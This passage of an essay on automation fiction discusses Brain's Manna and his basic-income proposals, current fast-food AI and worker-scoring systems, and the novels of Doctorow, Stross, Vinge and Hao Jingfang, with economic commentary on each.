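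Burt gives the best argument against the arrangement. On their walks he likes to remind Jacob that billions of people lived on a dollar or two a day while Jacob's family had a swimming pool, and that nobody helped them. A share would have cost those people between 500 and 1,000 days' income. When Jacob learns that he has a second share to give away, Burt is visiting a friend called Mike two doors down the hall. Burt takes the share and leaves that day, and Brain never mentions Mike again.

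## How Manna was received and how its forecasts fared

Brain put *Manna* online beside three essays. He forecast mass unemployment in *Robotic Nation*, argued in *Robots-in-2015* (2003) that few new jobs would follow, and proposed in *Robotic Freedom* (2003) paying every American citizen $25,000 a year. The payment would not have depended on whether a citizen's father had bought shares, so Mike, whom Burt leaves behind in the novella's welfare block, would have done better under this plan. Much of the argument in 2003 was about the essays, so it is hard to separate the story's effect from theirs.

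### $25,000 for every citizen

Brain began by arguing that all the money a company takes in ultimately comes from people spending it. If Wal-Mart replaced a million of its 1.3 million workers with robots, their wages would go to executives and shareholders, and a million people would have little to spend anywhere. Brain wanted to keep them spending by sending everyone a monthly cheque, which he compared to a permanent tax rebate and called "Turbo Capitalism".

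Brain also thought the stipend would free people to use their talents. J. K. Rowling wrote the first Harry Potter book while living on public assistance, and he guessed that millions of people with similar talent never got the chance. In his *Robotic Nation FAQ* he wrote that employers can play hungry people off against one another to drive wages down, and that a stipend would end this. In the bargaining model for Jane's wage, the stipend would raise her share of the difference because she could afford to turn down a bad offer.

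The money would be collected in a central account and paid out in equal parts. Brain listed sixteen possible sources, and said he didn't agree with all of them. Advertisements on the backs of banknotes would bring each citizen about $25 a year. Postage of a penny on every email might raise $100 billion, or roughly $330 each. His one working model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which paid every resident about $1,500 from oil money in 2002. The sources that could raise large sums were heavy taxes on very high incomes and a national mutual fund, which might receive 20 per cent of every company's shares and pay out the dividends.

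In his calculations, Brain gives the $25,000 annual stipend to every man, woman and child, so a family of four would get $100,000. With nearly 300 million Americans, the full stipend would have cost almost $7.5 trillion a year, when the economy produced about $10 trillion. Brain answered that he would phase it in over one or two decades, starting with $500 each in 2004 and $1,000 in 2005, and that the extra spending would soon double the size of the economy. If it rose by $500 each year, the stipend would not reach $25,000 until 2053, so later increases would have to be much larger to meet his schedule.

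The claim that cheques would produce growth is the weaker part of the answer. Cheques raise output only if the economy has idle workers or machines, and cheques funded by taxes leave other people with less to spend. The full plan, like the cheques Elon Musk proposed in 2026, can work only after robots have greatly raised output.

Some readers called the plan socialism. Brain replied that he was a capitalist who had started three businesses, and that his proposal had "nothing to do with government or collective ownership". That may be true of the stipend by itself, but a fund that holds a fifth of every company for all citizens is collective ownership, and it looks like a small version of the Australia Project.

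### The argument in 2003

On 24 July 2003 Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, asked its readers whether Brain's "Robotic Nation" was right. The post, *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), drew 1,457 comments. The post didn't mention *Manna*.

The first commenter quoted a forecast that by 2008 customers would order every fast-food meal from a kiosk or a screen in the table. (The sentence is missing from the version of the essay now on Brain's website.) He doubted the forecast because people had predicted the same for cash machines, and banks were still hiring tellers. Another reader answered that banks near him had cut their tellers' hours, and that some charged a fee to see one. Somebody else expected the robot industry to need millions of workers, and a reply pointed out that robots could work in the robot factory. One man wanted a law banning businesses from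 owning advanced robots, so that he could buy one and send it to work in his place.

The number of comments on Slashdot is evidence that Brain's essay got people's attention, but not that it changed their minds. At least one commenter already knew a similar story, since he said the essay reminded him of Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and summarised the plot.

Salon ran an article about Brain that September, and the technology blog Techdirt attacked his argument on 18 September in *Are We All Destined To Lose Our Jobs To Machines?* Its writer argued that automation takes over tedious jobs and opens up more fulfilling ones. He compared Brain's fear to the forecast of a "paperless office", after which offices used more paper than ever. He noted that most shops with self-service checkouts had not dismissed anyone, and that some had moved staff onto the shop floor to help customers. He also complained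 that Brain was trying to sell a novel and to patent robotic workers. That is a reason to check Brain's claims, but it doesn't make them wrong, and the novella was free to read online.

A commenter on the Techdirt post hoped Brain was right about leisure but found "the machine that tells the people what to do" very depressing. That machine is the main idea of *Manna*, and his remark is one of the few references to the story itself in these early arguments.

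Brain answered the same objection in his FAQ, though he was replying to readers' emails and didn't name Techdirt. He gave four reasons why robots would differ from earlier machines. Robots threatened half the labour force at once, whereas broom factories had threatened only broom makers. Robots would also build and repair other robots, so the new industry would employ few people. Earlier machines were tools that needed operators, but intelligent robots would compete with people like a second species. Finally, he said, the gains from rising productivity were now going mostly to the rich.

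Brain's first reason is weaker than it looks, because about two in five American workers farmed in 1900 and machines removed nearly all of those jobs. But that took several generations, and Brain forecast a change over two or three decades. His second reason covers only jobs in the robot industry, while Techdirt's writer meant new jobs anywhere, such as helping shoppers. His fourth is about who gets the money, so his case depends on the third. The reinstatement effect stops if robots can do any new task as well as a person and more cheaply. Otherwise, Techdirt's writer has the better argument.

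Brain also asked why, if the economy could create tens of millions of good jobs, it wasn't already doing so. One answer is that customers were still spending their money on existing goods and services. Once automation made those cheaper, customers would have more to spend on whatever the new jobs produced.

In October Brain made his case to a wider audience in a commentary, *Relax, Wage Slaves* (2003). He now suggested $25,000 or $30,000, rising as robots produced more, and predicted that a large Wal-Mart could go from 650 employees to 20 or fewer. He warned of "government welfare dormitories" but did not mention *Manna*. He had used the same phrase in "Robotic Nation", next to a *Time* report that New York's mayor had proposed housing homeless people on old cruise ships. That report is a likely source for the terrafoam blocks in *Manna*.

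### Two advocates of basic income

James Hughes, who taught health policy and ran the World Transhumanist Association, made fuller use of Brain. In *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Hughes (2003) started with the Triple Revolution memorandum and argued that the committee behind it had been right, but early. As Hughes read him, Daniel Bell had asked for evidence that productivity and unemployment were rising together across the whole economy. Hughes thought this was happening in 2003, because the United States had lost 2.7 million jobs since 2001 while output per hour kept growing. But by 2006 unemployment was below 5 per cent. Brain had allowed for this in his FAQ, where he wrote that economic growth might still solve the problem.

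Hughes quoted the opening line of *Manna*, about the Burger-G in Cary, but relied on "Robotic Freedom" for the policy. He described the stipend as a payment to every American adult, which would make it about a quarter cheaper than Brain's version. He valued Brain as a successful businessman who had reached the same conclusion as the left by reasoning that companies need customers.

Hughes also contrasted Brain with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that people could prepare for cheap digital workers by owning shares. But in *Manna*, Jacob gets out of the welfare block because his father bought shares. Hughes adopted the remedy in Brain's essays, an income for everyone, and passed over the one in the novella. He probably didn't need Brain to persuade him, since he traced the idea back to the French Revolution and also found it in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wanted to pay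 everyone a pension from birth.

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and long-standing campaigner for basic income, reviewed *Manna* for Basic Income News in 2014. He treated the story as a thought experiment and looked to Brain's essays for the claim that its technology was realistic. His conclusion didn't depend on the whole forecast, because he wrote that machines were already replacing some labour, whether or not they would ever replace all of it, and that basic income had to be part of the answer if society no longer needed everyone to work.

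Neither man wrote that Brain's work had changed his mind, and both were speaking largely to people who already liked the policy.

### The forecasts so far

Brain gave dates, so readers can check him.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers order every fast-food meal from a kiosk or table | 2008 | Kiosks spread later, and many people still order from a person |
| Airlines could start to remove pilots | 2015 | Airliners still carry two pilots |
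| Robots stack shelves and guide customers in big shops | 2015 | People still do most of this work |
| A $500 games machine does 10 trillion operations a second | 2020 | Correct |
| Completely automated shops | About 2020 | Large chains still depend on staff |
| First completely robotic fast-food restaurant | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Over half of American workers unemployed | 2055 | Not yet due |

Brain's dates don't always agree. In "Robotic Freedom", shops are fully automated around 2020, but in the early text of *Manna* most large retailers are still replacing their staff in 2030. His figure for 2055 is also a little higher than his own numbers support. The jobs he expected robots to take total 50 million of the 114 million in the 2000 census, or 44 per cent, but he called the list conservative and rounded up.

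Brain's forecasts about shops were badly wrong. He expected automated checkouts and kiosks to eliminate five million retail jobs between 2001 and 2016, but American retailers employed slightly more people at the end of that period than at the start. Walmart, his main example, has more workers now than it had in 2003.

Brain correctly predicted the speed of the games machine by extending Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months or so. Sony's PlayStation 5, released in November 2020 for $499, performs about 10 trillion operations a second, though it has far less memory and storage than he predicted. His mistake was to assume that capable robots would follow, because he thought what they lacked was "brainpower". A Slashdot reader objected at the time that robots were stronger than people but had nothing like the dexterity of human fingers and wrists, an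 objection that has held up better than Brain's timetable.

Brain's business case was sound, if the robot existed. In "Robotic Nation" a $10,000 humanoid replaces three people who each work six hours a day, and pays for itself in four months. At the 2003 minimum wage, those three workers cost about $93 a day, so the owner would recover the price in 108 days, excluding power and repairs. The forecast for 2031 depends on whether anyone can sell, for about $10,000, a robot that reliably cleans a bathroom.

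In 2026, software is taking over talking to customers faster than any other fast-food job. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the chain's voice system takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and that the number needing help from the crew has halved since January. McDonald's gave up a trial of automated ordering with IBM in 2024, but according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), in 2027 it will start installing a new system in the United States that takes orders, tracks stock and weighs the bags.

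Wilkins (2026) recalls in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* that in 2023 Checkers and another chain relied on low-paid contract workers in the Philippines for a service they presented as AI. Brain had expected work to go overseas as well as to machines, though he was thinking mainly of programmers and call centres.

### Burger King's Patty

In February 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a voice assistant in its employees' headsets. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported that 500 American restaurants were trying it. Patty runs on an OpenAI model, tells staff how to make menu items and warns the manager when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company aims to have it in 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of the year.

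Patty closely resembles Manna 1.0. It draws on the tills, the kitchen equipment, the stock and the digital orders, and Burger King told Restaurant Dive that these would form "one command center". Burger King customers scan a code to report a dirty toilet, much as customers at the fictional Burger-G press a button. The company also plans to automate staff rotas, which Manna did from its first day. Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, said "We should call it assistant manager", according to Business Insider's *Restaurant employees, meet your new AI coworker* (2026).

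After the customer complains, Manna gives the job to Jane and talks her through it, whereas Patty tells the manager, who decides whom to send. The chain in Brain's story dismisses its managers, but Roux says Patty should get managers out of the back office and in front of customers. In July Burger King added the role of "Your Way Champion", which QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026) describes as a restaurant manager. According to MediaPost's *Burger King Launches Whopper Guarantee, Guest-Focused 'Champion' Role* (2026), this person welcomes customers, checks that orders are right and fixes mistakes.

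Patty also detects "welcome", "please" and "thank you". Burger King told Durbin that this was "not about scoring individuals", but Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile* reports that managers can ask for a friendliness score for a restaurant or a shift. If only one person takes drive-through orders on a quiet shift, the shift's score is almost an individual score.

Other chains openly score individual employees. By early 2024, KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen had begun using a system called Riley, according to *Tech@Work March 7, 2024* (Chang, 2024). It records sound and video, and counts how often each employee offers a customer a larger size. Managers can see each employee's performance score.

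Domino's is closer to the later versions of Manna, which time every task and fire slow workers. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move*, interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. An app from a company called Drivosity scores every trip from 0 to 100 for speed, braking, acceleration and cornering, and the shop displays the results on a leaderboard. Kearney said that managers write up anyone who scores below 85, and that the system eventually locks those drivers out. Drivers can lose points for braking hard to avoid a crash. Drivosity also sells a feature that times how fast a driver walks from the shop to the car and back.

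Kearney said that "Drivosity can effectively fire people", but people still do part of the firing. As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up colleagues, whereas in *Manna* the software fires workers without human help. This is one worker's account of one shop, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity answered Waite's questions. The account shows that such a system can work much as Brain imagined, but not how many drivers have lost their jobs through one. The OECD's survey of employers is a better guide to how common these tools are, and it found them in most American firms, though often in far milder forms.

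Brain's fictional software works much better than most of the real products, and never gives anyone in the story a wrong instruction. A Starbucks barista told Business Insider that the chain's assistant takes 10 to 20 seconds to answer and sometimes freezes for a minute or more before failing to give an answer. Another barista said nobody in the shop used it. Jane can't ignore the program in the story because it checks every step, while workers can ignore an assistant that only answers questions.

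On the other hand, Brain was perceptive about why staff might welcome such a system. Jacob finds his shifts easier once the voice takes over. Taco Bell had automated ordering at more than 890 drive-throughs in October and says that workers there quit less, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because taking orders from a queue of cars over a bad headset is a miserable job.

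None of these similarities shows that a designer had *Manna* in mind. Roux told The Verge that Burger King had asked franchise owners and customers how to measure friendliness, which would explain that feature without *Manna*'s influence. Showing influence would require a record like Vonnegut's letter to Noble. Brain himself drew on what he saw around him. He opened "Robotic Nation" with a trip to McDonald's, where his children ordered dinner from a kiosk, and he wrote in *Robots-in-2015* that such companies had already split their jobs into parts that "any warm body" could do. An engineer would start with the same parts even without having heard of *Manna*.

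## Doctorow, Stross and Vinge: status, companies and skills after automation

Marshall Brain assumed in *Manna* that envy would disappear once everybody had the same income. Three novelists writing at about the same time thought something would stay scarce however much machines produced. In Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), it is other people's respect. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), companies turn into software and leave people unable to earn a place in the economy. In Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006), a famous poet goes back to school because nobody needs what he knows.

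### How Whuffie works

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian writer who was working for an internet civil liberties group at the time, set his first novel in Walt Disney World about a century from now. Energy is free and machines called makers hand out food. People who die come back as clones with their memories restored from a backup. Julius, the narrator, is more than a hundred years old and has seen "the death of the workplace and of work".

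Money has gone too, replaced by Whuffie, a score that anyone with a working brain implant can look up for anyone else. Doctorow later explained that network services calculate a person's score by polling the minds of everybody who knows them. The services give extra weight to the opinions of people the viewer respects, so two viewers may see different scores for the same person.

According to *Your Reputation Online* (Themes, 2005), baking a cake for the neighbours, for example, raises a person's Whuffie score, while causing a traffic accident or publishing clumsy prose lowers it. Julius's friend Dan has more Whuffie than the display can show, because he persuades isolated communities to join the rest of society and whole villages are grateful to him. Julius earned his own by writing symphonies and theses, then lost most of it by getting drunk, hogging library terminals and pestering professors.

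Machines do nearly all the dull work, and the little that remains, such as tending bar or mopping toilets, earns plenty of Whuffie. This makes economic sense because nobody needs the job to live, so anyone who wants a clean toilet has to make cleaning it worthwhile. Brain expected his stipend to give low-paid workers more bargaining power in the same way.

A person with no Whuffie can still eat, sleep, travel and use the network. As a student with no Whuffie, Julius lived in a tiny sleeping compartment and ate whatever he liked from the makers, but no restaurant would give him a table. Robots can build more restaurants, but they can't give everybody a table at the best one. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning that one person can have them only if somebody else goes without.

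### The fight for the Haunted Mansion

Groups of volunteers called ad-hocs run everything in the novel, including Disney World. The first ad-hoc took the park from its shareholders by cutting through the turnstiles and entering by the thousand. It then kept the rides open day and night for two weeks, so that the owners could only fight back in front of the visitors. Most of the owners' staff changed sides.

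Any group can take over from another in much the same way if the public prefers its work. People who resist a popular rival lose Whuffie, so they usually step down. This replaces ownership with approval, and works well only if the public can judge the work. At Julius's university, graduate students seized the sociology department and held back the professors, who set up rival classes outside. Both sides courted the students instead of teaching them. The students all got a credit but hardly any of them learned anything. The university closed the programme and replaced it with a distance course from another university.

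The main plot is about two rides. Somebody murders Julius, and while his friends are busy reviving him, a designer called Debra gets permission to rebuild the Hall of Presidents. Her version puts Lincoln's life directly into visitors' minds. Julius thinks she arranged the murder and wants the Haunted Mansion next. He loves that ride, and has raised its capacity from 2,365 visitors an hour to 2,600 by adjusting the carriages. He smashes Debra's equipment, and when people find out, they sympathize with her, so her score rises and his falls almost to nothing.

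A stranger then drives off in Julius's car, since somebody more popular could make better use of it. The hotel gives his room to someone else, and later the lift stops working for him. The guaranteed minimum is less secure than it looked when he was a student. He also has a damaged brain implant, and the standard cure would erase his memories of the past year. When he asks for another treatment, the doctor tells him that he doesn't have enough Whuffie to make it worth anybody's time to find one, so the score now limits access to medical research as well as restaurant tables.

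Julius turns out to be right about the murder. Dan confesses that he arranged it in return for Whuffie from Debra and her team. Debra had then restored herself from a backup made before they planned it, so she could honestly deny everything. Her score measures only what people believe, so it rises for most of a year and collapses only after the confession.

### Why Whuffie collects at the top

Doctorow has said several times that he never meant Whuffie as a recommendation. In *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies* (2016), he wrote that Whuffie "would make a terrible currency". People with high scores get more chances to raise them, and they can take credit for successes and blame others for failures.

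Suppose two ride designers do equally good work, but one has 100 points and the other has 90. Each month the park has one big project, which earns its leader 10 points, and the visitors want the designer with the higher score to lead it. After a year the scores are 220 and 90.

Money can accumulate in a similar way, but a rich man who buys dinner gives some of his money to the cook. In the novel, the couple who helped to seize the park can repeatedly use their standing to get the few things that are still scarce, and the people who serve them get nothing in return except, perhaps, a little gratitude.

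Doctorow also found reputation nearly useless for the three usual functions of money, which are expressing prices, paying for things and storing value. He doesn't think ratings do much to stop fraud either, because a crook on eBay can sell cheap goods honestly for years, build up a perfect rating, then take payment for expensive goods and vanish. He told The Guardian, in a remark reprinted in Gizmodo's *Cory Doctorow To Fans*, that he is "a deep Whuffie sceptic" and that such a system punishes unpopular opinions.

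Some readers thought better design would help. One who commented on the 2016 essay had built a system in which a sudden burst of one-star reviews damages the reviewers' credibility. That could protect somebody from a mob, but it wouldn't help the designer stuck on 90 points, because nobody has reviewed her unfairly. In *academic discussion of whuffie*, Doctorow (2003) passed on a different criticism from a blog about the novel's economics, that people could be shut out for things they hadn't done. The critic admitted that a stock market crash can also ruin the innocent, but thought a cash economy had at least some objective factors.

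### Manfred Macx gives his ideas away

The British writer Charles Stross knew Doctorow and hosted an online discussion of his novel in January 2003 (Stross, 2003, *Cory Doctorow*). The hero of Stross's *Accelerando* also lives on other people's goodwill, but Stross didn't get him from Whuffie, because he published the first chapter as a magazine story in June 2001, a year and a half before Doctorow's book came out. Banks is a likelier source. Stross writes in *Accelerando* (2005) that "money is a symptom of poverty", which is almost exactly the Culture's saying, and he thanks Banks's friend Ken MacLeod for reading early drafts.

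Manfred Macx thinks up inventions, patents them and signs the rights over to a foundation that lets anyone use them. Other people make fortunes from his ideas and look after him in return. A consumer group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, a Scottish band bought his transport pass, and law firms file his patents for free. The American tax authorities keep investigating him because they can't believe anyone can live like this without cheating.

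Macx never pays for anything, but somebody still pays the hotel. His way of life depends on a money economy in which grateful people get rich, and it would be no use to the hotel's cleaners, who have no patents to give away. From there Stross moves towards an economy without people in six stages:

1. Macx takes a call from a group of lobsters whose scanned brains are running on a computer and want to escape. According to Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, he introduces them to an entrepreneur who needs an AI crew for a project in space.
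2. Three years later he goes to Rome, where Stross has him "set the companies free". He has built a network of companies that own one another and run as software.
3. His daughter Amber gets away from her mother by signing herself over to a company that a trust holds for her benefit. She goes to work near Jupiter and founds a small state there.
4. A copy of Amber travels as software to an alien communications station near another star. Beyond it she finds the remains of a rich civilisation, and one of the beings still trading there turns out to be an intelligent corporate swindle.
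5. By the time she comes back, machine minds have taken apart the inner planets to build computers. Human refugees live in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere.
6. Amber's family wants everyone to leave before the machines reach Saturn. As Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando I* recounts, their party loses an election to people who would sooner stay put, but many voters go anyway.

The lobsters help them to get away. Decades earlier, Macx had found the lobsters a job without asking for payment. He believed that "only the generous survive", and the escape supports at least that belief.

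### Companies without people

In the first chapter, the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create, sell and swap subsidiaries so fast that by the time a tax bill arrives, the company it names no longer exists, though the same programmers still work in the same Mumbai offices. Stross begins with the automation of lawyers and owners, unlike Čapek, whose factories replace the workmen and keep the managers.

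The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows a company with no human members, if the founder's operating agreement puts software in charge and the founder then leaves.

Companies of this kind also change the demand problem because, contrary to Brain's assumption, they may not need human customers. Suppose a mine sells $100 of ore to a computer factory, the factory sells $100 of computers to a power company, and the power company sells $100 of electricity to the mine. Robots do all the work and each company owns the next. Nobody receives a wage or a dividend and no person buys anything, yet the three can go on trading. If they produce more than they need to replace worn-out machines, they can build more machines.

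On Lem's planet, the owners suffered when their customers starved. In the circle of companies that includes the mine, only the people outside it suffer, so the companies have no commercial reason to pay anyone a basic income. People and companies also compete for the same energy and materials, so the dismantled planets matter more in *Accelerando* than the lost jobs.

Economics 2.0 is Stross's name for the system in which the machine minds trade. They use detailed models of what each trader wants and how each would experience getting it, whereas money reduces everything to a price. No ordinary human can keep up, and people can join in only by altering their minds so drastically that little of the original person remains. Economists from the mercantilists to Marx and Keynes assumed that an economy exists to meet the needs of biological human beings, as Marszalski points out in *Speculations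 on the Future of Economic Models*, but Stross drops that assumption.

Call to Reason's *A Book*, a review written during the subprime mortgage crisis, disputes that the barrier exists. It notes that the financial products behind the crisis also looked baffling, but that anyone could understand them with enough effort, and asks why Economics 2.0 should be any different.

The objection is fair if understanding is the only difficulty. Even slowness needn't exclude people, because they could hire fast software to trade for them, as savers use fund managers now. But they would have trouble checking whether the software had cheated them, and they would need something to trade besides their labour, which machines can undercut. Somebody who owned a piece of Mercury could live on the rent if the machines respected their ownership. Stross's refugees own only things that the machines wouldn't pay for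 or could easily take.

### Robert Gu goes back to school

Vinge, a retired professor of mathematics and computer science, set *Rainbows End* in a much nearer future, in San Diego in 2025. Robert Gu was a great poet and an unpleasant man before he developed Alzheimer's disease. Doctors cure him and make his body young again, but he can no longer write poetry. Everyone else wears computers in their clothes and contact lenses that add images to what they see, but Gu can't even send a silent message.

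He moves in with his son's family and enrols at the local high school. Far Sector (2006) describes his classes as meant for people who can't keep up with this society. Some classmates are struggling teenagers, and others are old professionals whom medicine has also restored. The main subject is "Search and Analysis". According to MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision*, the school teaches it to young and old as "the heart of the economy". Students learn to ask a useful question, find the people and databases that can help answer it, and put the answers together.

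A school might teach a general method of finding things out instead of a trade because the method should stay useful for longer. Suppose a course costs $40,000 in fees and lost pay and raises a person's earnings by $10,000 a year. It pays for itself in four years, so someone who plans to retire in three would lose $10,000 by taking it. This is the usual economic reason why older workers don't retrain. It doesn't apply to Vinge's Robert, whose new body gives him decades of work. But if the skill goes out of date in three years, even a teenager would lose $10,000 by taking the course.

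Vinge assumed that people would remain better than software at asking questions and combining the answers. By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of both, so that advantage may not last.

Vinge is hopeful about retraining but shows that it is hard. Robert sneers at his classmates and makes little progress until he makes a deal with a teenager, Juan Orozco, who teaches him to use the wearable computer in return for help with writing. Robert never gets his poetry back, but he develops a taste for working out how machines do things. Other characters learn faster through just-in-time training, which loads a language or a profession into the brain. A librarian who learned Chinese this way keeps getting stuck speaking it, and Robert's daughter-in-law, an intelligence officer who has absorbed one speciality after another, breaks down.

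Some of Robert's former colleagues refuse to adapt. The university is shredding its library books to digitise them, and Macmillan's *Rainbows End* describes how elderly ex-professors plot to stop it. They are defending both the books and a world in which people were paid for knowing them.

### Work by the piece

Many people in *Rainbows End* earn money from small jobs they find through the network. Someone with a large problem offers a reward, and a contractor splits the work into parts and passes them on to people who may divide them again. Each of them expects a share if the whole project succeeds. Juan accepts one of these jobs from a stranger who appears as a large lizard and wants him to get to know the old people at school.

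An employer who expects to keep a worker for ten years has a reason to pay for training, but someone who buys a single task doesn't, so workers or the public have to pay for courses instead. Piecework therefore makes schools like Robert's more necessary and leaves workers with the risk of choosing the wrong course.

Vinge was more interested in the danger that people could each do a small, harmless-looking task while hardly anyone could see what the tasks added up to. A mysterious stranger offers to restore Robert's gift for poetry in return for a few favours. Robert doesn't know that the stranger is working with Alfred Vaz, an intelligence chief who is secretly developing a mind-control weapon. The library protest gives cover for a break-in at a nearby laboratory.

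In *Manna*, Jane knows she is cleaning a toilet, but the software decides how she does it. Juan and Robert, in *Rainbows End*, can work however they like but don't know what they are working on. Rules against close monitoring would help Jane, but Juan would need a right to know who the customer is.

### Who picked up the ideas

Whuffie has the clearest record among technologists, but the idea first came to the novel from the industry. In *"Down and Out" is out and about!*, deVilla (2003) recalls that Doctorow was already using the word at OpenCola, a software company, to mean reputation or "karma". In a review that Doctorow quotes, Paul Di Filippo traced the ad-hocs and their craving for Whuffie to online culture such as Slashdot, where readers already scored one another's comments.

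Jeff Bezos of Amazon reviewed the novel when it came out, and Doctorow (2003) put the review on his website. Bezos complained that *Star Trek* had never explained who gets a starship or a Picasso in a world without money, and praised Doctorow for exploring "a full-on reputation economy", which is what the book is about. But Amazon was already publishing customers' ratings, so there is no reason to think he got the idea for them from Whuffie.

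The word "Whuffie" did spread. Tara Hunt, a marketing consultant, used it in the title of her 2009 business book, *The Whuffie Factor*. Under Doctorow's 2016 essay arguing against reputation systems, a reader who had been a fan of Whuffie for over a decade wrote that they had begun building such a system and were studying earlier ones to avoid their mistakes. This is a documented case of influence, though a small one. A writer at Consult Hyperion, a digital payments consultancy, said in *Reputation, ratings and currency* that the essay had made him think, which shows the influence of Doctorow's criticism of Whuffie more than that of the novel.

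People who worry about AI still use *Accelerando* as a scenario. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a recent post on an AI safety forum, collects passages from each chapter so that others can read them as an account of how AI might take over gradually. It describes the novel as more optimistic than seems realistic, but about as optimistic as a future can plausibly be if nobody builds a powerful, friendly AI to set permanent safeguards. The post shows that the novel helps some readers picture a sequence of events, but doesn't suggest that it changed anyone's forecast. The post is also more about control over the future than about jobs.

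The economist Paul Krugman talked with Stross on stage at a science fiction convention in 2009, but the Stross books he has praised belong to a different series. Vinge has greatly influenced technologists, mostly through his earlier idea of the "Singularity", a point at which technical change becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows. Stross used the word as the title of the last part of *Accelerando*. There is much less evidence that *Rainbows End* led anyone to design a school or a retraining scheme.

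None of the three novels has become as popular with technology executives as Banks's have. Boucher and McAvan also name Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman as declared admirers of Banks.

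## Hao Jingfang's Folding Beijing: rationed time instead of unemployment

In most of these stories, machines take over the work because nobody in charge stops them, but in *Folding Beijing*, by the Chinese writer Hao Jingfang, an official refuses a process that would sort the city's rubbish without workers. About twenty million people go on sorting it by hand. The city has already dealt with much of its surplus labour by keeping the poor asleep for five-sixths of their lives.

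Hao posted the story on her university's online bulletin board in December 2012, a few months before she finished a doctorate in economics. Two Chinese magazines printed it in 2014. Ken Liu's English translation came out in 2015 and won the Hugo Award for best novelette the next year.

### Three classes on the same ground

In *Folding Beijing*, as translated in Uncanny Magazine, everything inside the city's Sixth Ring Road can fold. Skyscrapers bend double and pack into blocks, and the ground turns over to bring up the buildings on its other side. Three classes take turns over 48 hours. First Space, where officials and the rich live, has one side of the ground from six in the morning until six the next morning. Second Space, the middle class, then has the other side until ten at night, and Third Space has it from ten until six in the morning. When their turn is over, people sleep in beds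 that give off a gas.

| | Residents | Hours each per cycle | Total hours lived | Share of residents | Share of hours lived | City time per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Space | 5 million | 24 | 120 million | 6% | 13% | 4 h 48 min |
| Second Space | 25 million | 16 | 400 million | 31% | 43.5% | 38 min |
| Third Space | 50 million | 8 | 400 million | 63% | 43.5% | 10 min |

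Second and Third Space get the same total number of person-hours, but twice as many people share Third Space's total. A resident of First Space has three times as many hours as a resident of Third Space and shares the ground with a tenth as many people, so the gap between them in the last column is 30 to 1.

The city has enough room to give everyone equal time. One side of the ground can hold 50 million people at once, so two groups of 40 million could take turns, with 24 hours each. But First Space would have to replace its parks and low buildings with something like Third Space's housing, where a single person's flat measures six square metres.

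The hero, Lao Dao, is a waste worker of 48 who has lived in Third Space since birth, so he has been awake for about eight years. His shift runs from eleven at night to four in the morning, which takes up five of his eight waking hours. If he never takes a day off, he works an average of 17.5 hours a week. This is close to Keynes's fifteen-hour week but without the leisure, because he has only about ten waking hours a week left to eat, wash, shop and bring up a child.

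### The refusal at the banquet

The child is Tangtang, a foundling, and Lao Dao wants to send her to a kindergarten that teaches music and dancing. He has given up his morning meal to save for it, and reckons that a year of this will pay for two months. His figures put the fees at about 18,000 yuan a month, and he earns 10,000. (He also counts thirty meals in a month, though Third Space wakes only about fifteen times.)

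Qin Tian, a graduate student in Second Space who makes 100,000 yuan a month as an intern, offers Lao Dao 200,000 to smuggle a love letter to First Space and bring back an answer. The woman, Yi Yan, has married somebody else. Yi Yan, who works half days, gives Lao Dao another 100,000 yuan to keep quiet about the marriage and tells him not to worry because she earns that in a week.

Security robots catch Lao Dao outside a park. Lao Ge, who organises official events and grew up in Third Space, hides him and takes him to a banquet for the folding city's fiftieth anniversary. There Lao Dao overhears Yi Yan's husband, Wu Wen, talking to the old man who runs the city's operations. Wu Wen has seen equipment that dissolves waste in a solvent and recovers the useful materials cheaply. The old man asks about pollution, and Wu Wen admits there is still a little. The old man then asks what would happen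 to the tens of millions of people who lost their jobs, and goes back to his dinner. "Employment is the number one concern," his secretary tells Wu Wen, adding that others have suggested such things before.

Because Hao's city refuses to automate waste sorting, 20 million workers sort the rubbish of the 30 million people in First and Second Space. Each works a five-hour shift every two days, which comes to three hours and twenty minutes of sorting per person served. The work is useful, since the city recycles more than 80 per cent of its plastic, but it needs far fewer people. The other 30 million residents of Third Space sell food, clothes, fuel and insurance, and most people there understand that their economy depends on the sorters' pay.

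The old man can say no because he has no competitors. In *R.U.R.* and *Manna*, competition forces companies to automate, but Beijing has only one waste system, so its head loses no customers by running it expensively. Factories and farms outside the city are almost completely automated. First Space has many robot waiters and guards, and its supermarket has no visible staff.

### Lao Ge's economics

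Later, over leftovers from the banquet, Lao Ge explains why the city sorts by hand. When it made that choice, the economy was growing and so was unemployment. The government had tried printing money, which the Phillips curve, an observed link between higher inflation and lower unemployment, suggested would help. It didn't. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Labour gets dearer and machines get cheaper, until a machine costs less than a person. Output rises, and so does unemployment.
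2. Welfare and job protection make workers dearer still, so employers hire even fewer.
3. A country that wants to grow can't refuse automation altogether. Large automated farms and factories were how China caught up with Europe and America.
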